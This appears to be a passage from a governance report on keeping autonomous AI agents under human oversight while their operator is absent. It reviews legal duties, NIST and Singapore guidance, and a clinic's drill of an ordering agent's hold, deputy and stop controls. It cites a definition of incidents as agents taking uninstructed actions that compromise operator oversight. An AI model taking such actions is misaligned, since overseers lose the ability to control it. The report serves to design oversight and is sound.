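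Lawmakers have postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product safety law.

Neither article specifies what a system should do when its overseer stops responding, how soon a deputy must step in, or how long an agent may run with nobody watching. A regulator could reasonably argue that people cannot effectively oversee a system "in use" at the weekend if nobody is reachable until Monday, but that is an interpretation, and the articles set no deadline to test it against. A stop button is also no use if nobody is there to press it. An organisation could appoint one well-trained overseer and keep its logs for six months without having any plan for that person's absences.

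### What official guidance adds

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a programme on agents in February 2026. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) sets out three lines of work: industry-led standards, shared protocols that let agents work together, and research on security and on how agents prove their identity. It does not mention operator absence. The identity work continues, and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), published in October, is the second post in a NIST series on the subject. Reliable identities would help an organisation trace an agent to a person, but somebody would still have to check whether that person was present.

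*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST published with the National Security Agency and CISA, is more useful for an absence plan. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited supervision, though they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. It recommends building ways to stop an agent quickly, testing controls before relying on them, and running drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. It also recommends a channel for affected outsiders to report problems, which could have helped the worried members of DN42.

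NIST, NSA and CISA define an incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator imposed. If an agent keeps ordering gloves as instructed after its operator has died, that would not be an incident under this definition. The operator's absence might count as a "near-miss" if it created a foreseeable risk of an incident, but the definition of that term does not mention absence either. An organisation that adopts the agencies' practices should add a missing operator to its own list of events that trigger a response.

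Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It covers four areas: limiting an agent's risks in advance, keeping people meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls, and preparing users for their share of the responsibility. Its recommendations include checkpoints where a person must approve an action. A checkpoint would hold back a risky action while the approver was away, but none of the four areas deals specifically with absence. An organisation using the framework would still need to choose a deadline, a deputy and a fallback.

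### The clinics' results

In the clinics' drill, the last check-in was on Friday at 17:00. They also sent the agent a fake recall notice for a product they do not stock, to see whether urgent messages got through during the hold. The last row comes from the ten weeks before the drill.

| Test | Pass mark | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator receives a reminder | 90 hours after the last check-in | 90 hours | Pass |
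| Deputy learns of the absence | Within 97 hours | 96 hours 10 minutes | Pass |
| Deputy renews the lease or stops the agent | Before the hold at 120 hours | Deputy could not sign in | **Fail** |
| Agent's spending before the hold | No more than $21,000, with every order matching a shortage | 34 orders worth $17,000, all matching | Pass |
| Hold takes effect | No orders after 120 hours, and a test order rejected | No orders; test order rejected | Pass |
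| Recall notice reaches the duty clinician | Within 15 minutes | 4 minutes | Pass |
| Somebody restores ordering | Within 19 hours of the hold, by noon on Thursday | 18.5 hours | Pass |
| Operator catches planted errors | At least 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | Pass |

The deputy answered the phone on Tuesday at 17:10 and immediately tried to sign in. The login failed because the hosting company closed accounts unused for 90 days, and the deputy had last signed in seven months earlier, on the day they accepted the job. Only one administrator could reopen the account, and that person was off until Thursday. The deputy got in at 10:00 on Thursday, read the waiting messages, counted the stock and had the agent ordering again by 11:30.

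The clinics should judge the plan inadequate, even though it passed seven of the eight tests. The agent happened to be working properly that week. If it had been ordering the wrong drug on Tuesday evening, the deputy would have known but been unable to stop it for almost a day. The clinics were also lucky that service was restored in time. It came back half an hour before the deadline, and if the administrator had been away until Friday, they would have had to order by phone.

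It is better to keep the 90-day rule and make sure the deputy uses the account than to exempt it, because a powerful account that nobody uses is attractive to intruders. The clinics already planned for the operator and deputy to take turns placing orders by hand once a month. Now the deputy also signs in every month, stops the agent, confirms that a test order fails and restarts the agent. The managing director gets a message if the deputy goes 45 days without signing in, and a second administrator can reopen accounts.

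Five weeks later, the finance manager triggered another call to the deputy without warning. The deputy signed in and renewed the lease within 20 minutes, so the clinics changed the failure to a pass. In the next full drill, both the operator and the deputy should stay silent, because nobody has tested whether the managing director would appoint a replacement on Thursday morning.
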